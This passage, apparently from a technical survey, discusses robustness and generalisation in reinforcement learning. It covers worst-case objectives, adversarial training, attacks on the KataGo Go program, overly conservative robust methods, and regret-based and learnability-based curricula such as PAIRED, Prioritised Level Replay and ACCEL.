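| Mean success over all levels | 90% | 85% |
| CVaR over the worst fifth | 50% | 85% |
| CVaR over the worst tenth | 0% | 85% |
| Success on the worst level | 0% | 85% |

Policy A has the higher CVaR only if α is above about two-thirds. An engineer who can predict which levels A will fail may still prefer A and use something else for those levels. Otherwise, B is the safer choice.

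CVaR measures robustness only on the levels used to calculate it, so CVaR on the training levels does not directly measure robustness on unseen ones. Some comparisons of curricula calculate it on test levels, where it is a stricter measure of generalisation than the mean.

### Does robustness come first?

The argument that an agent must be robust before it can generalise runs as follows:

1. A new environment brings small disturbances along with its large changes. A robot that moves from a simulator to a warehouse has to cope with sensor noise and unfamiliar friction as well as a new layout.
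2. A policy that breaks down under small disturbances will also break down when they accompany large changes.
3. A policy must therefore tolerate small disturbances in order to generalise to such an environment.

The first premise is plausible for robots, and Xu and colleagues give the mismatch between simulated and real physics as one motive for robust methods. But the premise does not hold for every benchmark. An unseen Procgen maze has new walls, but there is no sensor noise in its images and no random error in the mouse's moves.

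The argument also gives no reason to expect that a policy that tolerates small disturbances will cope with large changes. It does not show, either, that a policy that cannot tolerate small disturbances will fail to generalise when there are none. Zhang and colleagues used 100 seeds to train agents to throw a ball at a box. These agents were much better than others at hitting boxes in new positions, but lost most of that advantage when their observations became noisy.

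Kirk and colleagues object more fundamentally to putting robustness first, since they class robust reinforcement learning as one problem within generalisation. The notation of contextual Markov decision processes makes their point clear. If each possibility in the uncertainty set is a context c, the robust objective asks for the policy with the highest value of

min over c of R(π, M_c),

while the usual objective asks for the highest average of R(π, M_c). The levels and the policies are the same, and only the way of summarising the scores differs.

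Xu and colleagues treat robustness and generalisation as separate aspects of trustworthy reinforcement learning. But the two overlap in their survey, which lists shifts between training and test tasks among the uncertainties that robust methods address. Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024) describes robust agents as excelling in familiar settings and generalising to unseen ones. If "robust" includes generalising, it is trivially true that an agent must be robust to generalise.

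Researchers can test the claim only if they can measure robustness without using new levels. One way is to measure how well an agent tolerates disturbances on its training level, then check whether that tolerance predicts performance in changed environments. Zhao and colleagues tested noise and lasting changes separately. They trained some walkers in an unvarying simulator and others with moderate variation of one kind, then tested both groups under stronger variation of that kind. They averaged the scores over 12 training runs per condition.

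| Variation in the test | Trained without variation | Trained with moderate variation |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 938 | 1,304 |
| Noisy actions | 920 | 1,952 |
| Lasting changes in mass, wind, friction and gravity | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Training with noise made these walkers more tolerant of stronger noise, but training with changed dynamics did not help them with larger changes. Results were more encouraging across all five simulated bodies, where training on varied dynamics often improved performance in new environments and also made policies more tolerant of noise. Training with noisy observations helped one simulated runner, HalfCheetah, cope with changed dynamics. Tolerance and generalisation therefore sometimes improve together. But training for either one could improve the other, so these results do not show that tolerance has to come first.

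Good performance on the worst training level is even less informative. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. In training, the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side on which the reward lay. The agent went to the correct side with probability at least 0.987 in both training configurations, so its worst-case score was high. But when Déletang and colleagues chose the reward's side at random, independently of the floor, the agent went to the correct side only about half the time, because it was following the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward position, had a success rate of 0.996 in the same test. A robust objective whose uncertainty set contained only the two original configurations could not have corrected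 the first agent, since it already did well on both.

### Training against an adversary

If a designer cannot list the possible disturbances, an algorithm can search for harmful ones during training. Pinto and colleagues introduced such a method in 2017 under the name robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL. As Packer and colleagues describe it, an adversary tries to destabilise a simulated walker while the walker learns. The method works as follows:

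1. The designer sets up two policies. One controls the walker's joints. The other, the adversary, pushes the walker's body with forces up to a fixed limit.
2. The walker trains while the adversary's policy stays fixed, so it learns to stay upright under the current pushes.
3. The adversary then trains while the walker's policy stays fixed. Its reward is the walker's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns which pushes do the most damage.
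4. The two take turns for many rounds, and the walker's final policy is then used without the adversary.

Training the walker against the adversary approximates the robust objective. The walker's training maximises over policies, and the adversary's training minimises over disturbances. The approximation may be poor because the adversary can produce only the disturbances it learns. If the force limit is very low, the pushes make no difference, and if it is very high, the walker may never learn to stand.

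Training against an adversary has had mixed success in improving generalisation. Zhao and colleagues tested a method related to RARL in which the adversary alters the walker's observations instead of pushing it. Compared with ordinary PPO, this sometimes improved scores under noise and under changed dynamics, but it often lowered them. The best scores came from simpler changes, either using policies with 16 units per layer instead of 64 or giving policies a bonus for acting less predictably, though neither change helped in every task.

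Xie and Zhang (2025) report a more favourable result on Procgen in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train two agents together, each with its own encoder and a policy network that turns the encoder's vector into an action. The two encoders produce different vectors for the same image. Each agent learns to act the same way on either vector, while also changing the encoders so that the difference between the vectors disrupts the other agent's policy. The aim is to make both agents ignore irrelevant features such as the background.

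Xie and Zhang trained agents on 500 levels of each of eight hard Procgen games. On the full range of levels, PPO's score averaged 2.87 over all of training, and the two agents trained with the adversarial method averaged 5.45 and 5.51. These averages combine raw scores from games with different scales. About 70% of the total improvement came from two games, BigFish and FruitBot, where PPO had learned very little. CaveFlyer and Dodgeball showed no clear gain. Each result comes from only three runs. The method also raised scores on the training levels, so part of the improvement may come from better learning in general.

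They support the method with a theorem about a policy's average return on all levels, ζ, and on the training levels, η:

ζ ≥ η − [2r_max / (1 − γ)] × (1 − M).

Here r_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and M is the probability that a randomly drawn level belongs to the training set. Robustness to irrelevant features enters the argument through a second bound, which concerns only η. The argument is therefore that robustness improves training return, which raises the guaranteed minimum on new levels. But the 500 training levels are a tiny fraction of the levels Procgen can generate, so M is almost 0. The term subtracted from η is then as large as the whole range of possible returns, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the case for the method depends on the experiment.

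### Specialised methods against standard ones

Packer and colleagues compared robust and adaptive methods with standard algorithms under a single protocol. They used six control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making simulated bodies run or hop. Each task had three versions. The fixed version kept physical parameters such as mass and friction constant, the random version drew them from a range around the usual values, and the extreme version drew them from outside that range.

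The standard algorithms were PPO and A2C, which learns a policy and a value function together. The robust method was EPOpt, which aims to maximise CVaR. It runs 100 episodes, each in a newly drawn environment, and updates the policy using only the 10 with the lowest reward. The adaptive method was RL², which gives the agent a memory of its recent actions and rewards so it can work out which environment it is in. Packer and colleagues let the RL² agents spend two episodes in each environment and scored the second, so the test allowed mild adaptation and was not zero-shot.

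The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks and five runs. Interpolation means training and testing on the random version. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of the success rates on three harder tests, which train on one version and test on another: fixed to random, fixed to extreme and random to extreme. A recurrent network has a memory, unlike a feed-forward network.

| Method | Network | Fixed environment | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
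|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3% | 72.2% | 60.8% |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5% | 41.0% | 21.6% |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

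Packer and colleagues conclude that the standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised ones, but EPOpt with PPO is an important exception. It had the highest interpolation score and improved on ordinary PPO in extrapolation, though A2C extrapolated best. The gains came from the three tasks in which actions are continuous forces, and it did worse than PPO on the other three. On Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, EPOpt nearly doubled PPO's interpolation score.

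In most of the failures, the algorithm never learned the task at all. EPOpt with A2C succeeded only 2.5% of the time in the fixed environment where it had trained, so its low score elsewhere is weak evidence about whether robust objectives help. One possible cause is that EPOpt collects 100 episodes before each update, so a run of 15,000 episodes has only 150 updates. PPO passes over each batch several times and can learn more from each one. RL² also trained poorly on most tasks, but on Pendulum the version with A2C interpolated almost perfectly and reached 82% in extrapolation.

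The extrapolation score is also a poor test of EPOpt, because two of the score's three parts involve training in a fixed environment. With only one environment, EPOpt can't concentrate on the hard ones and just picks the least successful episodes. A similar problem arises when environments vary but each is played only once. If policy B from the earlier example plays one episode on each of 100 levels, it fails about 15, so the worst 10 are all failures, just as they are for policy A. When the only outcomes are success and failure, a method that plays each level once can't distinguish a hard level from bad luck.

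The study is evidence against the claim that agents need a robust objective to generalise. Without one, A2C trained on varied environments succeeded in about three-quarters of tests in similar environments. Robust objectives can still help, since EPOpt improved PPO considerably on some tasks.

### Superhuman Go programs and their weaknesses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether mastering a complex task makes a policy robust. If it does, programs that outplay the best humans at Go should be very hard to exploit, so they tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

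KataGo learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could place stones and pass like any other player. During training it could also run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, though it had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

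The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, a threat that KataGo did not detect. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

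The adversaries lose to human amateurs and beat KataGo only by exploiting specific weaknesses. The cyclic attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, already in use by KataGo's developer, was to start a small share of training games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The second was to alternate between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

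The first two defences stopped the attacks that the programs had trained against. For example, one defended program quickly learned to beat each new adversary more than 95% of the time, and after nine rounds it beat all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the defended programs.

| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
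|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Cyclic, last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

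Training the separate adversary in the fourth row took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The vision transformer reached professional strength but was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks, so the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore positions that expose mistakes both sides make. Adversarial training did make attacks harder when the program searched more deeply.

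These results suggest a different order from the one in the prerequisite argument, with generalisation coming before robustness. Most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, and a human who can defend against one can defend against the others. The defended programs had learned to beat particular adversaries without learning the general danger of a ring of stones. They lacked robustness because they had failed to generalise from the attacks in their training. This fits Kirk and colleagues' classification of robustness as part of generalisation. They leave multiplayer games out of their survey but note that an opponent can in principle count as part of the environment's dynamics, in which case each adversary is a new level.

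KataGo is also a counterexample to the strict claim that generalisation requires robustness. It learned by playing against itself, yet it beats human professionals, who play differently, so it generalises well to most opponents despite its severe weakness against a few. An agent can therefore do well on average without being robust to worst-case opponents. Robustness is required if generalising means doing well against every opponent, but only because that definition already includes it.

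### The cost of being too cautious

Packer and colleagues point out that robust training may lower a policy's performance in many environments to keep it from failing in a few. The loss is not always large. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, walkers trained with noisy observations scored 3,683 when the noise was removed, while walkers trained without noise scored 3,724. This difference is well within the variation between runs.

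The loss from robustness depends heavily on the size of the uncertainty set. In the earlier example with four next states, the least likely is a fall, which has a probability of 0.1. As the set's radius grows, the worst-case distribution puts more probability on the fall. At a radius of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, the set contains a distribution in which the fall is certain, and the robust value of the action drops from 7.4 to 0.

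*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves that this happens in general once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the environment. The worst case then puts all the probability on the worst possible next state, so the problem becomes maximising the lowest possible return, regardless of the actual probabilities. Suppose a robot can cross a bridge with a 1% chance of falling or take a detour with a 0.1% chance. At this radius, both routes are valued as if the robot were certain to fall, so the objective does not favour the safer one.

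Excessive caution can also come from a mathematical shortcut. The robust objective is NP-hard to solve for arbitrary uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. As Xu and colleagues explain, researchers therefore often assume that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. This makes the problem manageable but allows combinations of conditions that could never occur. For example, a floor could be icy wherever the robot needs grip and rough wherever it would benefit from sliding. A policy optimised for such a floor will be too cautious on any real one.

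One remedy is coupled uncertainty sets, which link the uncertainty in different states, for instance by requiring friction to be the same everywhere. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) traces this idea to 2012, and objectives that blend ordinary and worst-case return to 2006. A blend can change which policy is chosen even when the worst case has little weight. In the example with 100 levels, policy B beats policy A once success on the worst level counts for more than about 6% of the total. Distributionally robust methods guard against the worst probability distribution over environments instead of the worst single environment, and Xu and colleagues report that this can make policies less conservative.

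More recently, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed that each update should maximise ordinary return under the constraint that worst-case return does not fall. Suppose the current policy averages 85 and scores 60 under the worst disturbance. The constraint would rule out an update that raised the average to 90 but lowered the worst case to 50, but would allow one that raised the average to 88 and left the worst case at 60. The algorithm cannot calculate the worst case exactly, so it relies on a lower bound that is easier to estimate. The constraint also protects only the robustness that the policy already has, so a fragile policy may remain fragile.

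The same trade-off occurs in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded moves. A common precaution is to treat every unrecorded move as if it earned the lowest possible reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that this is equivalent to a robust objective with a particular uncertainty set. The precaution keeps the agent from relying on moves whose results it can only guess, but it also discourages good unrecorded moves, which an unfamiliar level may require.

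*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for comparing robust methods, includes some that are more selective. RORL trains the policy to act similarly in slightly altered versions of the recorded states, and lowers its value estimates for those versions according to how much ten separate estimates disagree. RSC is meant to identify which parts of a state have no causal effect, then shuffle or alter them in the recorded data. In the T-shaped maze, RSC would change the floor and leave the reward in place if it identified the floor as irrelevant. It could not do so from the original training data alone, because the floor and the reward always changed together in that data.

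None of these remedies deals with levels that no policy can solve. If the uncertainty set contains a maze in which walls surround the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so the robust objective cannot rank them. CVaR has the same problem if the worst share consists entirely of such mazes. Some curricula therefore minimise worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case return, since regret is 0 on a level where even the best policy earns nothing.

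## How a curriculum chooses training levels

To minimise worst-case regret, a training algorithm has to find levels on which the agent does much worse than it could. Several curricula search for such levels, while others search for levels that the agent solves only some of the time. An agent that starts from scratch, or tabula rasa, can still follow a curriculum, so the contrast researchers often draw between the two is misleading.

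### Starting point and choice of levels

An agent can start from random network weights or from weights shaped by human data or earlier training. In either case, its levels can come from a fixed distribution or from a curriculum. For example, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts with a random policy and generates mazes to suit it as it learns. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human players and then trained on a curriculum of changing opponents.

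| Starting point | Fixed distribution of levels | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Cobbe and colleagues' Procgen agents, trained on 200 equally likely levels | Dennis and colleagues' maze agents |
| Earlier training | Wang and Ammanabrolu's language models, trained on an unchanging mix of text adventures | AlphaStar |

If a pretrained agent with a curriculum outperforms an agent that started from random weights and trained on random levels, the improvement could come from either the pretraining or the curriculum, so a fair test changes only one of them.

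AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is hard to place in the table. It starts tabula rasa, with random weights and no human games, but it learns by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. If each new version of the opponent counts as a new level, as Kirk and colleagues' definitions allow, self-play is a curriculum. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, also count changing opponents as an adaptive curriculum, and give AlphaStar as their example.

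AlphaZero's board and rules never change, and no algorithm compares possible opponents to decide which would teach it most. One could therefore argue that it trains on a single level, if opponents do not count as levels. Even then, its success would not show that an agent can do without opponents of rising strength. Testing this would require training the same randomly initialised network against opponents of fixed strength. Comparing AlphaZero with its predecessor AlphaGo, which imitated human games before it played against itself, mainly tests the effect of the starting point.

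### Random levels and hand-built ladders

Domain randomisation draws every level from a fixed distribution, regardless of how well the agent is doing. Useful levels may therefore be rare. Dennis and colleagues point out that obstacles placed at random on a grid seldom line up into walls, so an agent trained this way gets little practice with corridors. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that random generation in a car-racing game produced tracks of average complexity with few sharp turns.

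A designer can instead order levels by difficulty and move the agent up as it improves, as Avalon's designers did. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes three ways to set this order: increase a parameter in small steps, edit a level to make it more complex, or rank levels by their measured features.

Each curriculum of increasing difficulty requires design decisions that may not carry over to another environment. POET, an evolutionary method that generates terrain for a simulated walker, keeps only terrains on which the walker's return is between 50 and 300, a range that does not apply to mazes. The designer may also misjudge which levels are hard for the agent, since a large maze with one long corridor can be easier than a small one full of dead ends.

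### Regret and PAIRED

An algorithm that adapts levels automatically needs a score for each level. Suppose the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and the algorithm can choose among four mazes:

- In the sealed maze, walls surround the cheese and no policy can reach it.
- The hard maze has a route to the cheese, but the mouse has never found it.
- The mouse solves the half-learned maze 50% of the time.
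- It solves the easy maze 95% of the time.

One rule is to pick the maze with the lowest return. The sealed and hard mazes tie at 0, so this rule may pick the sealed one, from which the mouse can learn nothing. Training makes the problem worse, because the hard maze's return rises once the mouse begins to solve it, while the sealed maze's return stays at 0. Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to minimise the agent's return, and it generated mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, they had an adversary twist the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They raised the adversary's strength gradually over 300 rounds of training, but at full strength it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

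Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π* of V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here θ is the level and V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on it. The regret is 0 on the sealed maze, 1 on the hard one, 0.5 on the half-learned one and 0.05 on the easy one. A rule that maximises true regret therefore picks the hard maze.

The best policy for a level is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent, in a method they call Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist provides the comparison. Training repeats these steps:

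1. A third network, the generator, builds a maze. It places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both students play the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In the sealed maze, both students score 0, so the generator gets no reward for building it. In the hard maze, the regret estimate is 1 if the antagonist succeeds at least once and 0 if it never does. PAIRED can therefore find a hard level only if the antagonist already outperforms the protagonist on it.

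Dennis and colleagues argue that PAIRED also tends to produce levels in order of increasing difficulty. Suppose rewards are discounted by γ = 0.999 per step and the protagonist fails in two mazes that the antagonist solves, one in 20 steps and the other in 200. The regret is about 0.98 in the shorter maze and 0.82 in the longer one, so the generator gets a higher reward for the shorter maze. Once the protagonist has learned to solve it, only longer mazes still produce regret.

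In practice, the generator learns slowly because it receives only one score after placing many objects, which makes it hard to identify which objects mattered. Jiang and colleagues also found that in the car-racing game the generator often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist.

### The minimax-regret guarantee

The argument for PAIRED includes a proof about the end of training. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If training reaches such an equilibrium, and the antagonist and generator together are playing their best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist's policy is one that achieves

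min over π of [ max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ].

No other policy has a lower worst-case regret. Under three further conditions, this policy succeeds on every level where success is possible:

- Every possible return counts clearly as a success or a failure, and all successes are worth more than all failures.
- The returns within each group differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.
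- Some single policy succeeds on every solvable level.

The second condition, that the gap between the worst success and failure exceeds the spread among successes, can fail in an ordinary maze. With γ = 0.999, a success after n steps is worth 0.999ⁿ. The condition then holds only if every success is worth more than 0.5, which requires episodes to end within about 690 steps. In longer episodes, a very slow success is worth so little that a policy could minimise regret and still fail on some solvable level.

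Dennis and colleagues show with a small example that maximising worst-case return can select a policy that never succeeds. One policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and another earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second. Maximising worst-case return selects the first policy, because its worst return is 0 and the second's is −1. Minimax regret selects the second policy, which succeeds where it can, because its largest regret is 1 and the first's is 100. In another of their examples, maximising average return selects policies that average 80 but fail on some levels over a policy that averages 75 and succeeds on every level.

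The guarantee doesn't cover policies that are still learning, and training may never reach an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider PAIRED unlikely to reach one, because the students and the generator are neural networks and the resulting optimisation problem lacks the structure needed to prove convergence.

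### Prioritised Level Replay

Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) was the most successful of the three methods that AdA's designers compared, and it does not need a trained generator. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced it for any environment that can reproduce a level from its seed. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses at random whether the agent plays a new level or replays an old one. After the episode, it scores the level by how wrong the agent's value function was.

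The error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and V(s) is the value that the network predicts for state s. A weighted sum of this error and later ones estimates how much better the episode went than predicted:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later errors count. PLR scores a level by the average absolute value of A_t over the episode. Jiang and colleagues reason that a level far beyond the agent's ability gets a low score, because the agent always fails and correctly predicts failure. They expect a higher score on a level the agent has just begun to solve, where its results vary and its predictions are often wrong.

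PLR ranks the levels by score and draws a replay level from a mixture of two distributions:

P_replay = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C.

P_S favours highly ranked levels. At one setting, it assigns four levels probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. P_C favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time, whose scores are therefore based on an outdated policy. ρ sets the balance between P_S and P_C. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that the sampling and scoring usually run on a batch of levels in parallel.

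The original score does not measure regret, since it rises whenever returns are unpredictable. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced it in 2021 with scores closer to regret. One is positive value loss, which counts only the steps that went better than predicted:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ max(A_t, 0),

where T is the length of the episode. The other, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), averages R_max − V(s_t) over the episode, where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level.

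They also changed which episodes update the policy. In Robust PLR, the agent still plays new random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but its weights change only after replayed levels. Jiang and colleagues justify this by treating level selection as a game with two teachers. One teacher picks levels with maximum regret and supplies a share p of the training levels, and the other supplies random levels. At equilibrium, the policy's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

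2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For mazes worth 0 or 1, the bound is 0.1 if 95% of the training levels come from the regret-maximising teacher. If only half do, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee at all. When every training level comes from this teacher, the bound is 0 and the policy has minimax regret. The agent thus gets a stronger guarantee from less training data. The proof assumes that the teacher maximises true regret, whereas the algorithm has only estimates.

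PAIRED generates levels but does not select among old ones, PLR generates levels at random and selects which old ones to replay, and domain randomisation only generates levels at random. Jiang and colleagues therefore combined PAIRED's generator with replay, which reduced the number of overly simple racing tracks.

### Editing levels with ACCEL

Replay cannot improve on the levels that random generation happens to supply. As the space of possible levels grows, good training levels become rarer, especially for a skilled agent. Parker-Holder and colleagues address this with ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It adds a step to Robust PLR:

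1. The agent trains on a level with high estimated regret.
2. The algorithm makes a few random changes to this level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal.
3. The agent plays the edited level without updating its weights, and the algorithm estimates regret.
4. If the estimate is high enough, the edited level joins the stored levels and can be edited again later.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms. Small edits accumulated over many rounds, and the mazes developed more walls and longer routes, although no rule required complexity. ACCEL uses the agent's estimated regret to decide whether to keep an edit, so unlike POET, it does not need a fixed range of returns.

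ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes mazes where this assumption can fail. If a locked door is in a side wall, the agent can ignore it and walk to the goal. If the door instead blocks the only route, the agent must first find a key. The two mazes are almost identical, but an agent may solve the first easily and fail to solve the second.

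The available edits also limit which levels ACCEL can find. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies Robust PLR and ACCEL to levels that may or may not distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. In CoinRun, a level distinguishes the two if the coin is away from the end wall. An agent that always runs right has high regret on such levels, so a regret-based curriculum should replay them often, even if they are rare. But in that study, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL depended on the random generator for the first distinguishing levels.

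### Learnability

The scores used in practice may differ considerably from true regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these scores in JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation environment. They took an agent trained with PLR and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten ranges of its success rate. MaxMC was slightly correlated with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent could already solve. Positive value loss varied so much that it often gave mastered levels high priority.

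Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value predictions were poor because the robot sees little of its surroundings. The four mazes show how poor predictions could distort the choice of levels. If γ and λ are 1 and the network predicts one value for each maze, each A_t is the return minus that prediction. If the network wrongly predicts 0.7 for both the half-learned and the easy maze, every success counts as 0.3 better than expected. Positive value loss is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the half-learned maze and 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 for the easy one, so the algorithm prioritises the maze that the mouse has nearly mastered.

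Sampling for Learnability, the method that Rutherford and colleagues propose, does not use value predictions. It scores a level by its learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate. They interpret p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With its default settings, the algorithm works as follows:

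1. It generates 5,000 random levels and runs the current policy for 2,000 steps on each, without training.
2. It calculates p(1 − p) for every level and stores the 1,000 highest.
3. It trains the policy for 50 rounds on 256 levels at a time, half from the stored levels and half newly generated.
4. It then starts again with 5,000 new levels.

The table compares the scores for the four mazes, assuming this time that the network's value predictions are exactly right.

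| Maze | Return | True regret | MaxMC | Positive value loss | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Maze chosen | Sealed or hard (lowest return) | Hard | Half-learned | Half-learned | Half-learned |

Domain randomisation would pick each maze a quarter of the time, and a hand-built curriculum would present them in the designer's order. PAIRED would pick the hard maze if its antagonist could solve it, and the half-learned maze otherwise. ACCEL would train on the half-learned maze and then try edited versions of it.

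Only true regret distinguishes the hard maze from the sealed one. MaxMC does not, because the mouse has never earned a reward in either. This may not be much of a drawback, since a mouse that always fails in the hard maze gets no reward to learn from. It may learn more from the half-learned maze and then be able to solve the hard one.

Learnability also differs from regret by scoring very hard and very easy levels alike. A maze that the mouse solves 5% of the time and one that it solves 95% of the time both have a learnability of 0.0475, while their regrets are 0.95 and 0.05. Sampling for Learnability therefore gives no special weight to the agent's weakest levels, and the minimax-regret guarantee does not cover it. The method also plays 10 million steps before each set of 50 training rounds, which is practical only with a fast simulator. The learnability formula requires levels that end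 in success or failure, though Monette and colleagues extend it to other deterministic environments by using the variance of the return.

### When true regret stalls

A curriculum that measures regret perfectly can still select levels from which the agent learns nothing. Monette and colleagues call this regret stagnation and credit the idea to Beukman and others (2024). In their example, returns lie between 0 and 1, but the agent cannot earn more than 0.7 on one level, so its regret there never falls below 0.3.

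A curriculum that maximises regret can get stuck on levels where the agent cannot improve, because the agent cannot see something it needs to know. Suppose two mazes look identical. Each has two doors, and opening the wrong one ends the episode. The cheese is behind the left door in one maze and the right door in the other. The best policy for either maze alone always succeeds, but an agent that has to play both can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a regret of 0.5 in each. The curriculum will keep choosing these two mazes over a third with a regret of 0.4, even if the agent could easily learn the third.

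The guarantee is also of little use here, because no policy can bring worst-case regret below 0.5, so a policy with a regret of 0.5 on all other levels still counts as optimal. Success on every solvable level is not guaranteed either, because no single policy solves both mazes. Learnability does not remove the problem, because an agent that succeeds in half its attempts by chance has a learnability of 0.25, the highest possible value.

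Monette and colleagues do improve on the requirement that training reach an equilibrium by luck. In their method, NCC, the teacher is a list of probabilities y, one for each stored level, and it maximises

Σ y_i s_i + α × H(y).

Here s_i is the score of level i. The entropy H(y) is larger when the probabilities are more even, and α sets its weight. If the scores are the true regrets of the four mazes and α = 0.5, the best probabilities are about 8% for the sealed maze, 61% for the hard one, 22% for the half-learned one and 9% for the easy one. The entropy term keeps the teacher from putting all the probability on one level and makes the teacher's optimisation problem mathematically well behaved. Monette and colleagues prove that, if the teacher learns much faster than the agent, training finds an approximate equilibrium, where neither can improve its own result by small steps.

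This is a local result, so a better policy may exist elsewhere. The proof assumes a fixed, finite set of levels and a score such as regret, for which the teacher's gain is the agent's loss. It does not cover learnability. For the practical version, Monette and colleagues dropped some of the proof's assumptions because keeping them made performance worse.

### New scores and new sources of levels

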